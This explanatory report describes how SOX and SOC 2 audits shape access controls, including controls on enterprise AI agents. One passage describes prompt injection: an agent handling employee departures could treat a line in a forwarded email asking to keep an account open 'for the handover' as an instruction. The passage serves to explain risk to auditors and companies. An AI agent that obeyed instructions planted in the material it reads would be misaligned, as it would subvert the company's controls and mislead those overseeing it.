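# How SOX and SOC 2 audits shape controls on enterprise AI agents

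## What a controls audit attests to, and what an AI agent changes

In a controls audit, an independent accountant examines the measures a company uses to prevent or detect errors and misuse in its systems. Two kinds matter most for business software in the United States. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a 2002 federal law, requires public companies to report on their controls over financial reporting. SOC 2 is a private standard under which software suppliers have an accountant examine how they protect their customers' data. In both, auditors spend much of their effort on access, meaning who can log in to a system and what they can do there. This used to concern employees and ordinary programs, but it now also concerns AI agents, which are language models connected to tools and credentials so that they can take actions in company systems over several steps.

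### One login, from rule to opinion

A control is a rule, check or technical limit meant to prevent or detect errors or misuse. One of the simplest is removing the login of an employee who has left. A company might require the personnel department to tell IT of every departure the same day, and IT to disable the account within 24 hours, which is a preventive control. If a manager also checks the open accounts every quarter for people who have left, that check is a detective control.

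Organizations sometimes fail to remove a former employee's access. *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee*, a February 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how an intruder entered a state government's network through such an account. Sometimes there is very little time to remove access. On 18 February 2025, a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies fired twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in an online meeting. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment (2026) alleged that the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account at about 4:50 p.m., so an attempt to connect five minutes later failed. Muneeb was allegedly still connected at 4:55 and issuing commands to a government database at 4:56. The brothers deleted about 96 databases over several hours, according to *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the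 department's May 2026 press release on Sohaib's conviction for conspiracy to commit computer fraud.

An auditor evaluates a control's design and its operation separately. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing internal control at US public companies, calls a design deficient when the control is missing or would miss its objective even if everyone followed it. Operation is deficient when a well-designed control does not run as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence. If the Akhters' employer had a rule to cut off both accounts before the meeting and somebody overlooked one, the deficiency was in operation, but if it had no such rule, the deficiency was in design. The 24-hour rule above would also have been deficient in design in their case, because IT could have followed it by disabling Muneeb's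 account the next morning, after the databases were gone.

The auditor needs evidence to judge whether a control operates as designed, and the PCAOB ranks four ways of getting it. Asking is the weakest and is never enough by itself, because the head of IT will probably say that the department always disables accounts on time. Watching a technician disable an account is stronger. Inspecting documents, such as the personnel department's ticket and the system's record of when the account closed, is stronger still. The strongest is re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the control. For the quarterly check, the auditor would match the payroll list against the list of open accounts again.

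One or two late removals do not necessarily make the control ineffective, because the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. The auditor has to test the control directly and may not infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts.

Management then asserts that the company's controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of its financial year, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether they were. That opinion covers the controls as a whole, so the auditor does not vouch for the leaver control in particular.

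Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, which sets out auditors' general duties, the opinion carries "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. The standard puts no percentage on it. At a public company, the assurance covers only whether a material weakness exists. A material weakness is one or more flaws that leave a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement, an error in the accounts large enough to matter to investors. A former employee's login to the ledger could be part of a material weakness. The auditor need not test controls over logins that could not be, such as those to a site for office party photographs.

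### Audit, attestation and certification

Accountants use "audit" more narrowly than most people do, to mean the examination of financial statements and, at public companies, of the internal control behind them. Attestation is the broader term. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101* applies it to engagements in which a certified public accountant (CPA) reports on subject matter, or on an assertion about it, for which another party is responsible. An examination engagement gives readers reasonable assurance, as an audit of financial statements does, while a review gives only limited assurance, as staff of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) explain in the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*.

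SOC 2 is an examination. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, stressed that it is "not a certification" and that a licensed CPA has to perform it. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The distinction is less clear than Pawlicki's remark suggests. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, a former association of accreditation bodies, quotes the international vocabulary standard, which defines certification as a "third-party attestation". In practice, the two differ in what the customer receives. A certificate states that the company met the requirements, while a SOC 2 report describes the supplier's controls and gives the CPA's opinion on them, so a customer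 can learn what the supplier does when employees leave.

### The vocabulary of access

An auditor who wants to trust what a piece of software does has to look underneath it. An accounting program may block every payment that has no purchase order, but the block is worth something only if nobody can switch it off or alter the program unnoticed. IT general controls (ITGCs) are the controls on which the reliability of such automated processing depends. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance on IT audits from the accounting firm, gives the four traditional domains:

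- user access, or who can get into programs and data;
- program change, or who may alter a program and after what tests and approvals;
- computer operations, which include scheduled jobs and backups;
- program development, the building or buying of new systems.

One set of general controls can support many applications, as the accountancy body ACCA points out, so a flaw in those controls can affect all of them. Access is especially sensitive because, as the accounting firm KPMG warns, anyone with an administrator's "super-user" access can bypass other controls.

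Access starts with an identity, the account under which a system recognises a person or a program. Authentication verifies that whoever presents the identity is entitled to use it, for instance through a password or a code on a phone. Authorisation determines what the identity may do, such as read the ledger, change a supplier's bank details or approve a payment.

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task needs. Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction so that no single person or program can both start and approve it. Companies apply the same idea to software by stopping the developer who wrote a change from installing it in the live system. A small firm may not have enough staff for this, in which case the PCAOB has the auditor evaluate what the firm does instead. Permissions also accumulate as people change jobs, so managers conduct periodic access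 reviews to confirm or remove each account's permissions. *Are IT General Controls Outdated?*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, lists access reviews among the general controls an auditor might consider.

Service accounts and OAuth tokens make it harder to remove access when an employee leaves. A service account is a login that software uses instead of a person, and a departing administrator may know its password. An OAuth token is a credential that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. If an employee granted a token to an outside application, it can stay valid after the employee's own password stops working, unless somebody revokes it.

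### An agent among the users

Enterprise AI agents need identities and permissions like any other user. COSO is a committee of accounting and auditing associations whose control framework companies widely use for SOX. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pulls the trial balance and detailed ledgers, reconciles them, opens tasks for staff to follow up, escalates exceptions and compiles a package for review.

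BDO distinguishes three ways to deploy an AI agent. The agent may be built into the company's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software that keeps the ledger and tracks orders and stock. It may be an outside program that works through the user interface, reading the screen and clicking as an employee would. Or it may be "headless" and connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange instructions and data without a screen. The type of deployment affects what an auditor is likely to find in the records. An agent that works through the user interface can look just like the employee whose login it uses. One that connects through an API will usually appear as a service account or a token. The powers of a built-in agent may depend on settings that few people at the company have ever opened. In each case, BDO advises the auditor to find out whether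 and how the company's existing access controls cover the agent.

Suppose the company hands the leaver control to an agent, which reads the personnel department's messages and disables accounts. A fixed script could do this too if the messages always came in one format, and it would treat the same message the same way every time. The agent chooses its own steps. If a message says that "Maria in Leeds" finishes on Friday, the agent may search the directory, find two Marias, look up their offices and pick one. The company wants this flexibility, but it makes a correct result on Monday weaker evidence that the control will work on Tuesday. COSO contrasts the static logic of older rule-based bots with generative AI, whose output is probabilistic and whose performance can shift when a vendor releases an update. It recommends treating the output as a claim that needs validation.

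People also make mistakes, but more slowly than an agent can. An agent that misreads a date format could lock out several hundred employees before anyone arrives at work, so COSO wants controls that stop small errors from spreading. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. A line in a forwarded email asking that one account stay open "for the handover" might be enough. A script that only matches names against a list avoids this problem because it doesn't interpret text. A clerk can be fooled by the same email, but may call to check.

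Auditing standards fit an AI agent imperfectly. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on an individual, if the ITGCs around it are effective. That expectation makes most sense for software that behaves the same way each time. When auditors test whether a control operates effectively, they also consider the authority and competence of the *person* performing it, and it is not obvious what would show that an agent is competent.

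COSO uses the term "reliance" for cases where management depends on AI output in a control without sufficiently re-performing or independently checking the work. In an example from BDO, AI matches journal entries to their supporting documents, and management approves the posting based on the match alone. If the control owner repeats the match and documents the review, there is no reliance. ITGCs can matter in both cases, but they matter far more in the first, because no other check would keep a bad match from reaching the ledger.

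Companies are already using AI agents while this remains unsettled. For *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. 85% of organisations reported using agents in production, that is, in live business systems, and 43% reported using shared service accounts for them. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, so it had an interest in alarming answers. The categories also overlap, and the 43% is a share of organisations, not of agents. In *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of security chiefs by Okta, another vendor, a much lower 21% reported using shared credentials or broad-permission service accounts for agents. The two surveys asked different questions, and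 both figures are rough.

Even at the lower figure, the practice is common enough to matter, because a shared account brings back the leaver problem in a worse form. When the company retires the agent, it cannot disable the account without stopping every other program that uses it. While programs share the account, the log may show only the account's name, not which program acted.

### Three questions for an audited control

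A company can pass its audit with checkbox assurance, which is evidence that satisfies an auditor without changing how likely a failure is or how much damage it would do. Three questions help to recognise it.

**Does the control change what the account can do?** Disabling a former employee's account prevents logins, but a signed policy against such logins leaves the account unchanged, as does an access review in which the manager approves every name. Logs and alerts don't change what the account can do either, though they can limit the damage if somebody reads them in time. That is hard to count on when an agent makes hundreds of changes in an hour.

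Audit evidence is stronger when it comes from a source the audited party does not write to. A directory's automatic timestamps are better evidence than a spreadsheet of removal dates that IT filled in the week before the auditor came. A record at an outside provider that the company's administrators cannot edit is better still. An agent's own summary of what it did is weak evidence, like the spreadsheet, and the log of the system in which it acted is better.

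An audit opinion does not measure how much a control improves outcomes. The PCAOB sensibly has auditors test controls directly, since a year without errors may be luck, but a control can pass that test every year and still prevent very few losses. Measuring its effect requires comparing companies that have the control with similar companies that do not, and counting the misstatements or break-ins in each group. Even that comparison may overstate the audit's benefit, because companies that volunteer for an examination may already have been more careful.

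## Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 and access management in public companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies had cost investors about $85 billion, according to *SEC Poised to Expand Audit Attestation Exemption*, an article by the accounting firm Weaver. WorldCom's managers had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary network costs as investments, so the company appeared to make a profit. The company's procedures did not stop people from putting those entries into the ledger.

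Section 404(a) requires management to report every year on whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to attest to that assessment. Section 404 is a few sentences long and does not mention passwords or user accounts. Congress left the details to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, and to the PCAOB, which the same Act created.

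The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes such control, in simple terms, as the controls that give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable and follow accepted accounting principles. By 2002 most large companies kept their ledgers in software. User accounts became part of the audit because anyone who could change the software or its data could change the books, whatever the paper procedures required.

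### From the income statement to an administrator's login

The PCAOB has auditors work from the top down, starting with the financial statements and following the risk of a material error to the controls that address it. For example, the auditor of a manufacturer that reports $900 million of revenue might treat any error above $10 million as material.

Revenue is almost certainly a significant account, meaning one with a reasonable possibility of containing a material misstatement. The auditor makes that judgement before considering any controls. PCAOB's *AS 2110*, the standard on assessing risk, has auditors presume a risk of fraud in how a company recognises revenue. The auditor then breaks the figure down into assertions, including occurrence (the recorded sales took place) and completeness (no sales are missing).

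For each assertion, the auditor asks what could go wrong. For example, an employee under pressure to meet a sales target could enter an invoice for goods that never left the warehouse. The manufacturer might prevent this with an automated control in the billing program that blocks a sale until the warehouse system has recorded the shipment. The auditor can test the control by trying to post a sale without a shipment record.

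But the billing program stores its data in a database, and a database administrator could bypass the block by inserting a false sale there directly. A developer who can install code in the live system could remove the block on 30 December and restore it on 2 January. The company therefore needs ITGCs that restrict both kinds of access. The auditor needs evidence that these controls work, so a list of database administrators becomes part of the evidence about revenue.

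*AS 2110* includes both dangers among the risks that auditors have to understand: unauthorised access that leads to the recording of non-existent transactions, and IT staff who gain privileges beyond their duties and so break down the segregation of duties. A system matters to the auditor only if a chain like the one above connects it to a significant account. The PCAOB does not treat the assessment of these risks as a separate IT audit.

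Auditors often trace the chain with a walkthrough, in which they follow a single sale from the customer's order to the ledger, using the same documents and screens as the staff, and question the people who handle it at each important step. A walkthrough can reveal systems missing from the list, such as a small program that copies shipment records from the warehouse to billing every night under its own service account. KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024) lists incomplete identification of systems among the common causes of failure, particularly at companies going through SOX for the first time. The missed systems include databases, operating systems and supporting tools.

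How much the auditor tests depends on the risk that a control will fail and that its failure would amount to a material weakness. The opinion covers the controls as of the last day of the financial year. The auditor needs evidence that they worked for a sufficient period before that date, which can be shorter than the year. If the company replaced a bad control in time, the auditor does not have to test the old one for the opinion on internal control. A company whose former employees kept their logins until August could fix the process in September and still receive a clean opinion as of the end of December. That is reasonable for investors reading the annual accounts, but the opinion is little help to anyone who wants to know whether an intruder could have used one of those logins in June.

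### The 2007 change to a risk-based audit

Larger companies first had to comply with Section 404 for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. The costs were much higher than many had expected. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies in early 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The surveyed companies had average revenue of about $5 billion, so they could bear the cost, but smaller companies faced many of the same fixed costs.

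Part of the expense came from the PCAOB's first standard for auditing internal controls, Auditing Standard No. 2. It required auditors to walk through every major class of transactions and to give two opinions, one on management's assessment and one on the controls themselves. Management had no comparable guidance, so many companies worked from the auditor's standard and documented everything the auditor might ask about.

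On 23 May 2007 the SEC unanimously approved guidance for management, largely in response to complaints that Section 404 was complex, burdensome and expensive, according to the law firm Cahill's memo *SEC Guidance Regarding Management’s Report on Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2007). Under the guidance, managers should start from the risks to the financial statements, as auditors now do. For IT, they should evaluate only those general controls that other controls need to work properly and consistently. The SEC also made clear that reasonable assurance is not an "absolute standard of exactitude" (Posner, *SEC's Guidance to Management on Evaluating Internal Control*, 2007).

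The rules for auditors changed at the same time. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) replaced the first standard for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2007, and the PCAOB later renumbered it AS 2201. Auditors no longer had to give a separate opinion on management's assessment. They could skip testing redundant controls, use what they had learned in earlier years and rely more on the work of a competent and objective internal audit department. In a companion rule, the SEC (2007) added a definition of material weakness to its regulations.

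The 2007 changes shortened the list of systems whose access companies had to document for SOX. They also gave companies a financial reason to control access well on the remaining systems. If IT general controls (ITGCs) are effective, the auditor can test automated controls less, and in some cases doesn't have to repeat last year's test. Otherwise, the auditor needs other evidence that the financial figures are right, which makes the audit more expensive.

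### What companies built for the auditors

Much of today's access management in finance departments developed around what an auditor can test. Many companies used to handle access informally, for example with a phone call to IT when somebody joined. A phone call leaves no record to inspect, so companies replaced it with provisioning, in which a new user's manager requests specific permissions, the system's owner approves them and IT grants them under a numbered ticket.

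To test provisioning, a careful auditor takes the list of new accounts from the system itself and looks for the approval behind each one. Starting from the request tickets would be easier but would miss any account that an administrator created without approval, because that account would have no ticket.

Removing access works in a similar way and starts from personnel records. Transfers between departments cause more trouble than departures. When a billing clerk moves to the credit department, the new manager requests new permissions, but the old manager has no particular reason to ask for the old ones to be removed. The clerk may then be able to both issue invoices and write them off. KPMG lists late removal after transfers among the access failings that lead to adverse opinions on internal control.

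The quarterly access review is meant to catch access that should already have been removed, but its quality varies a lot. A manager who receives a spreadsheet of 600 permissions with names like "FI_AR_CHG_03" will probably approve them all, and the signed spreadsheet will look the same as one that a manager studied for a day. Better reviews describe each permission in words, stop managers from approving their own access, and check later that IT removed whatever the managers rejected.

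Companies record incompatible permissions in a segregation-of-duties matrix, a grid that lists the same sensitive tasks along the top and down the side, with a mark wherever one person should not be able to do both. Creating a customer and approving that customer's credit limit would usually get a mark. The grid is hard to apply because an ERP system can have thousands of individual permissions, bundled into roles, and two roles that look harmless can conflict when one person holds both. Specialist companies soon began selling software to find these conflicts, and SAP, the largest maker of ERP systems, bought one of them, Virsa Systems, in 2006. Where a team is too small to separate two tasks, the company usually accepts the conflict and has somebody else review the transactions.

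Administrators need a different approach because their work requires the power to bypass other controls. Many companies keep administrator passwords in a digital vault. An administrator checks out a password for a few hours and gives a reason, and the vault records the session. The recording is useful only if someone other than the administrators reviews it. Companies also try to keep developers out of the live system, but this has become harder. KPMG reports more deficiencies in change management as companies give developers more freedom to release their own changes.

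Identity-governance software combines these processes. It collects accounts from many applications, matches them to the personnel records, routes requests for approval, sends out the quarterly reviews and stores the results for the auditor. Other suppliers arranged their products around the same audit categories. TIBCO's *IT Controls to Consider*, part of a software manual, has separate headings for access to programs and data and for application changes, and describes the risk to the financial statements under each.

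These processes all depend on the account being visible. Personnel records do not list AI agents, so adding or retiring one triggers nothing unless the company assigns it a human owner and registers it some other way. Accounts created in an application that the governance software does not cover will not appear in any review.

### When an access deficiency becomes a material weakness

Auditors sort deficiencies by severity and report the least serious to management in writing. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting, so auditors report it to the board's audit committee. If there is even one material weakness, the auditor must issue an adverse opinion on internal control, which investors can read in the annual report.

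Suppose the manufacturer's auditor finds that 14 people can write directly to the billing database, though only three need to. The auditor has to judge whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls would miss a misstatement as a result, and how large the misstatement could be. The company's record of correct sales figures does not help it much, because severity does not depend on whether an error has happened. The amount exposed is large, since all $900 million of revenue passes through that database.

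The company may still have a compensating control. If the finance department compares billed sales with shipping records every month and investigates every difference above $200,000, it would probably notice a false sale long before the errors reached $10 million. A $15 million threshold would be too high to help, and the comparison is also useless if the same 14 people can alter the shipping records.

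Several small deficiencies can add up to a material weakness when they affect the same financial statement account. Access deficiencies are especially likely to combine in this way because a single database or login system may support dozens of controls.

In its annual report for the year that ended on 2 September 2018, the American warehouse retailer Costco reported ineffective IT general controls over user access and program changes in some of the systems that support its financial reporting. Management then had to treat the automated and manual controls that depended on these general controls as ineffective too, because the problem could have affected them. Costco, which had about $142 billion in annual revenue, had identified no misstatement and did not change any earlier results, but it still had to tell investors that its internal control was not effective. It reported effective controls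 again the following year.

A company can receive an adverse opinion on its controls and still receive a clean opinion on its financial statements. The auditor can test the figures more directly, for example by matching recorded sales to bank receipts, and conclude that they are fairly stated even though the controls are ineffective. Costco received a clean opinion on its financial statements that year.

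KPMG cites a review of Section 404 disclosures from 2004 to 2022 by Ideagen Audit Analytics, a data company, which found that IT had for the first time become the issue auditors cited most often in adverse opinions. Companies may have become worse at controlling their systems, but it may also be that more of their accounting now runs on software, or that auditors examine IT more closely. The ranking also doesn't show how many of these weaknesses led to incorrect figures.

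### Evidence on outcomes

Researchers have compared companies with and without reported weaknesses, and companies with and without an auditor's attestation. Companies with better controls generally did better, but few of the comparisons can show that an audit caused the difference.

In a 2012 MIS Quarterly article, Chan Li, Gary Peters, Vernon Richardson and Marcia Weidenmier Watson compared managers' earnings forecasts at companies that had and had not disclosed material weaknesses in IT. Managers at the companies with IT weaknesses made less accurate forecasts, which fits the idea that they were working from worse information. The link was strongest for weaknesses in data processing integrity, and weaker for those in access and security. That makes sense, because a program that calculates wrongly corrupts the numbers every day, while an unnecessary login does so only if somebody misuses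 it. However, the study shows only an association, and a badly run company could easily have both poor IT and poor forecasters.

Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay studied smaller companies exempt from auditor attestation, comparing the growth of their audit fees with that of non-exempt companies between 2003 and 2014. According to Mondaq's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation*, a legal news item, they estimated that the exemption saved 5,302 companies $388 million. They also estimated that about 9.3% of the exempt companies that reported effective controls in fact had ineffective ones. They had to infer that share because no auditor had given an opinion on those controls.

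Their 2017 article in the Journal of Accounting and Economics also estimated the cost of the misreporting, attributing about $719 million in lower operating performance to problems that companies did not fix and $935 million to a delayed fall in market value. The two amounts should not simply be added together, because poorer performance is a real loss to the owners, while a delayed fall in the share price mostly moves money from the people who bought too early to the people who sold to them. The $719 million alone is larger than the saving in fees, but it assumes that an auditor would have found the problems and that management would then have fixed them.

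Peter Iliev came closer to isolating the law's effect in a 2010 article in the Journal of Finance. Companies could delay compliance with Section 404 if their public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. A company with a float of $80 million is probably much like one with $70 million, so if a difference appears when only the larger one has to comply, the law is more likely to be the cause. Iliev found that compliance led to more conservative reported earnings, but it was costly and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. The results come from the expensive years before the 2007 reform. Because they concern Section 404 as a whole, they do not separate the auditor's contribution from management's.

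Alastair Lawrence, Miguel Minutti-Meza and Dushyantkumar Vyas reported in 2018 that companies with publicly disclosed data breaches were more likely to have deficiencies in their financial reporting. The simplest explanation is that the two problems have a common cause, since a company that is careless with customer records may also be careless with its ledger. If so, a clean SOX opinion might give customers some evidence about a company's security in general, but it would not follow that the SOX audit prevented any breaches.

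There is fairly good evidence that Section 404 made companies report more carefully, and some evidence that weak controls are associated with worse information. The evidence for access controls is thin, and none of these four studies tested whether quarterly access reviews prevent misstatements.

### Systems outside the audit, and the SolarWinds ruling

Because the SOX audit starts from significant accounts and works down to the logins of the systems behind them, it leaves out systems with no connection to those accounts. A database of customers' medical histories may be the most sensitive system a company owns and still be left out, as may its source code. If intruders steal the histories and the company correctly records the cost of the lawsuits, the theft causes no error in its financial statements. The Center for Audit Quality's *Cybersecurity and External Audit* (2019) explains that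 auditors consider unauthorised access as a risk to the financial statements.

The SEC briefly seemed as if it might extend accounting law to security in general. In October 2023, it sued SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, and the company's chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. Intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' Orion product, and thousands of customers installed them before the attack, known as SUNBURST, was discovered in December 2020. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), the SEC had never before based accounting-control claims on technical security failings.

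The SEC based the claim on Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act rather than on Section 404. This older provision requires public companies to maintain "internal accounting controls" that, among other things, give reasonable assurance that assets are accessed only with management's authorisation. The SEC argued that SolarWinds' source code, databases and products were assets, so poor security around them broke the law. It had already had some success with this theory. Steptoe & Johnson's *New York Federal Court Refuses to Extend Accounting Controls Requirements* describes a similar case that R.R. Donnelley & Sons, a communications and marketing company, settled in June 2024. Because the company settled, no judge examined the argument.

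In the SEC's case against SolarWinds, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the agency's broad reading of "accounting" controls on 18 July 2024. He read "accounting" as limiting the controls Congress had in mind to those over how a company records, reconciles and reports its transactions. The SEC's reading would have let it regulate the padlocks on storage sheds and the length of employees' passwords. The court also dismissed most of the claims about what SolarWinds had told investors. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, the surviving claims concerned allegedly misleading public statements about the company's access controls and password practices.

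The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025, but the SEC then dropped the case. The agency's notice of 20 November, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), announced a dismissal with prejudice, so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC added that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the joint filing did refer to the 2024 ruling.

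One district court's reading does not bind other courts, but the SEC will probably hesitate before trying the theory again. The ruling does not change how Section 404 applies to accounting systems, so a company that lets 14 people write to its billing database can still have a material weakness. SOX usually does not cover write access to a product's source code, although giving 14 people that access may do far more harm to the company's customers.

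### The SEC's proposal to exempt more companies

The SEC may soon reduce the number of companies whose access controls an outside auditor must examine under SOX. Congress and the SEC have already exempted the smallest public companies and many newly listed ones from Section 404(b), which requires the auditor's attestation. It now applies to "large accelerated filers", which have a public float of at least $700 million, and to many of the smaller "accelerated filers". The categories overlap, and companies must retest their status every year. *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) quotes SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce as saying that companies and their lawyers need "flow charts, cheat sheets, and lots of caffeine" to work it out.

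On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to keep the attestation requirement only for large accelerated filers and to raise their threshold to $2 billion. According to the SEC fact sheet *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), a company would have to exceed the threshold two years in a row and have filed reports for at least 60 months, so even a very large company would be exempt for its first five years on the market.

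The SEC's proposal would reduce large accelerated filers from 35.4% of public companies to 19.2%, or about 1,150 of the 5,976 companies in its data. The effect on Section 404(b) is larger than this drop suggests because accelerated filers would also become exempt. The SEC expects 1,721 more companies to become exempt, according to Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Significant Overhaul of Filer Status Framework*. These counts roughly match the SEC estimate in the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR’s Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* that about 60% of the companies now under Section 404(b) would become exempt.

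The SEC's main argument is that lighter rules would encourage more companies to go public and stay public. Ho, in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*, connects the proposal to Chairman Paul Atkins' aim to "Make IPOs Great Again". Supporters can also point out that the remaining large accelerated filers hold 93.5% of the total public float, so most of the money in the market would stay in companies with an auditor's opinion on their controls. The law firm Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) explains that management would still have to assess its controls under Section 404(a), and that the audit of the financial statements would continue.

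Opponents doubt that the attestation keeps many companies off the market. Governance Intelligence's *CII criticizes dropping smaller company ICFR auditor attestations* reported that when the SEC proposed a smaller exemption in 2019, one critic presented research that found no evidence that small companies were still holding down their public float to avoid the cost. In the same debate, Bert Fox of the accounting firm Grant Thornton argued that smaller companies often have few accounting staff and limited IT systems, which raises the risk of ineffective controls. Audit firms and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents them, unsurprisingly support the requirement, since the firms earn fees from attestations. Fox's point is still plausible, because it is hard to segregate duties among three finance staff.

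Georgiev (2026), a law professor with no such fees at stake, supports simpler categories but urged the SEC in July not to adopt the proposal in its current form. Georgiev argued that Congress designed the relief for new companies as a temporary on-ramp, and that the SEC would make it the permanent default for about 81% of domestic companies. Georgiev also questioned whether the SEC has the authority to make such a large change without Congress. When Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, reviewed the comments on the proposal, the SEC had received more than 160. Many supported simplification, but they differed on how far to extend the exemption.

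Auditors of the newly exempt companies would still have to understand each company's IT and the risk of unauthorised access, but they would not have to test the controls. In an ordinary audit of financial statements, they may choose to check the balances directly. For example, an auditor could confirm the manufacturer's sales with its customers without checking who can write to the billing database. Some auditors would still test access controls because this saves them other work, especially where there are too many transactions to check by hand. If the auditor does not test them, investors would have only management's assurance that the access controls work, and the study by Ge and colleagues suggests that roughly one such assurance in eleven is wrong.

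The SEC had not adopted a final rule by autumn 2026. If one takes effect in 2027, a company with a calendar financial year would reassess its status as of 31 December 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

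## SOC 2 and access management at software suppliers

A SOC 2 examination can cover who can change a software supplier's product and who can read the data customers keep in it, which SOX audits usually leave out. No law requires suppliers to have a SOC 2 examination, but many business customers now ask for the report before they sign a contract.

### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

SOC 2 grew out of a problem in auditing financial statements. A health insurer may pay another company to process its claims, but it still has to report the cost of those claims correctly, so its auditor needs evidence about the processor's controls. If the processor has fifty clients, fifty auditors might ask to visit. Under Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), issued in 1992, the processor could instead hire one CPA to examine its controls and give the report to every client's auditor.

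SAS 70 applied only to controls that affected customers' financial reporting. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010), many CPAs used it for other subjects anyway, such as the privacy of customer information, and people wrongly believed that going through the process made a company "SAS 70 certified." Companies were also moving their data to cloud providers, which increased demand for reports on security. Jay Heiser, an analyst at Gartner, complained in ESJ (2010) that many of these providers treated SAS 70 as a certification. Some claimed that it addressed security and privacy, although it was only a guideline for preparing an auditor's report.

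In 2011 the AICPA introduced three reports for different purposes. SOC 1 serves the original purpose of informing customers' financial auditors. SOC 2 covers security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC 3 covers the same subjects in a short report that anyone may read. Auditors restrict the use of a SOC 2 report to customers and other named readers because people who know little about internal control could easily misunderstand it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011).

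Contracts helped make the voluntary SOC 2 report a condition of sale. SCL's *Goodbye SAS70, Hello SSAE16*, an article for technology lawyers, raised the question of whether IT contracts should now refer to SOC 2 instead of SAS 70. A supplier facing such a clause has to get the report or negotiate an exception. Underhill (2026) reports in *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* that large buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 to evaluate a supplier's security. SOC 2 is still not a universal requirement, even in finance and healthcare, according to Built In's *Here's Why Startups Shouldn't Over-Rely on SOC 2*.

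*Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* (Schoenfeld, 2024) found that 29% of S&P 500 companies had a SOC audit, including about 62% of the index's information technology companies. The figures do not separate SOC 2 from other SOC reports.

### The supplier writes its own controls

The AICPA sets the criteria for SOC 2, the supplier writes controls to meet them, and the auditor tests those controls. For example, criterion CC6.2 requires a supplier to remove a user's credentials when the user is no longer authorised to have access, but it gives no deadline. One supplier may promise to do this within 24 hours and another within five working days. The auditor judges whether each deadline is suitable, then tests each supplier against its own. A removal that takes three days would fail the test only at the first supplier, so a supplier that wants a report with no failures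 has a reason to set a longer deadline.

Suppliers also influence what the criteria mean for them, because many criteria end with the words "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) ties these objectives to the supplier's commitments to its customers, such as those in contracts and privacy notices, and to how its system should work. The auditor therefore has much more to test controls against if a supplier of AI agents promises customers that a person will approve every payment than if it promises only that the agent will be "helpful".

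A SOC 2 examination of the security category uses 33 "common criteria". Seventeen come from COSO's control framework, and the remaining 16 cover access, system operations, changes and risks such as those from vendors. The other four SOC 2 categories each add their own criteria.

Every criterion comes with points of focus, which illustrate what a suitable control may address. The AICPA does not require an auditor to assess whether the supplier has addressed each one. Its 2022 revision changed the points of focus but not the criteria. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) says the revised points encourage suppliers to consider every type of access, including system and service accounts, and that they now include the testing of software patches. Drata, which sells compliance software, highlights the periodic review of credentials to find inappropriate service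 accounts.

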